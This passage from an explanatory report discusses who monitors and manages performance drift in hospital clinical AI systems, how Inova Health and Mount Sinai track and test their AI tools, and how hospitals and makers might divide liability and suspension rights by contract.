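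According to Rotalinti and colleagues, new regulatory guidance gives the maker primary responsibility for monitoring and managing drift. But the maker can't see when a ward is relying on a faulty score. The hospital can warn its staff, order extra tests or stop using the system without waiting for a new version. The maker is usually responsible for recalibrating and retraining a commercial product. A hospital that builds its own model has both roles.

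Large hospital groups struggle even to keep track of their AI systems. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* describes Inova Health in Virginia, which has about 70 AI features in use, adds 12 or more a month, and used to track them in Word documents and spreadsheets. Mount Sinai in New York has more than 100 uses of AI, about a third of them developed in-house, and an independent laboratory that tests higher-risk tools before use and monitors them afterwards. Both are adopting a commercial monitoring platform. The article focuses on that platform, so it is not independent evidence that the platform works. Inova's chief data and AI officer estimates that standard sets of measures cover about 95% of the monitoring a tool typically needs. Results by disease variant would probably fall in the remaining 5%, which staff have to add for each system.

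The law on who pays for harm is less settled. *Medical AI could move from treatment to prevention* (2026), a news release about an article from Imperial College London, calls for clear rules on how doctors, developers and hospitals share liability. A hospital and a maker can settle some of this by contract before an outbreak, including who may suspend the system at night, how quickly the maker must investigate an alarm, and who pays for the reference tests and sequencing.
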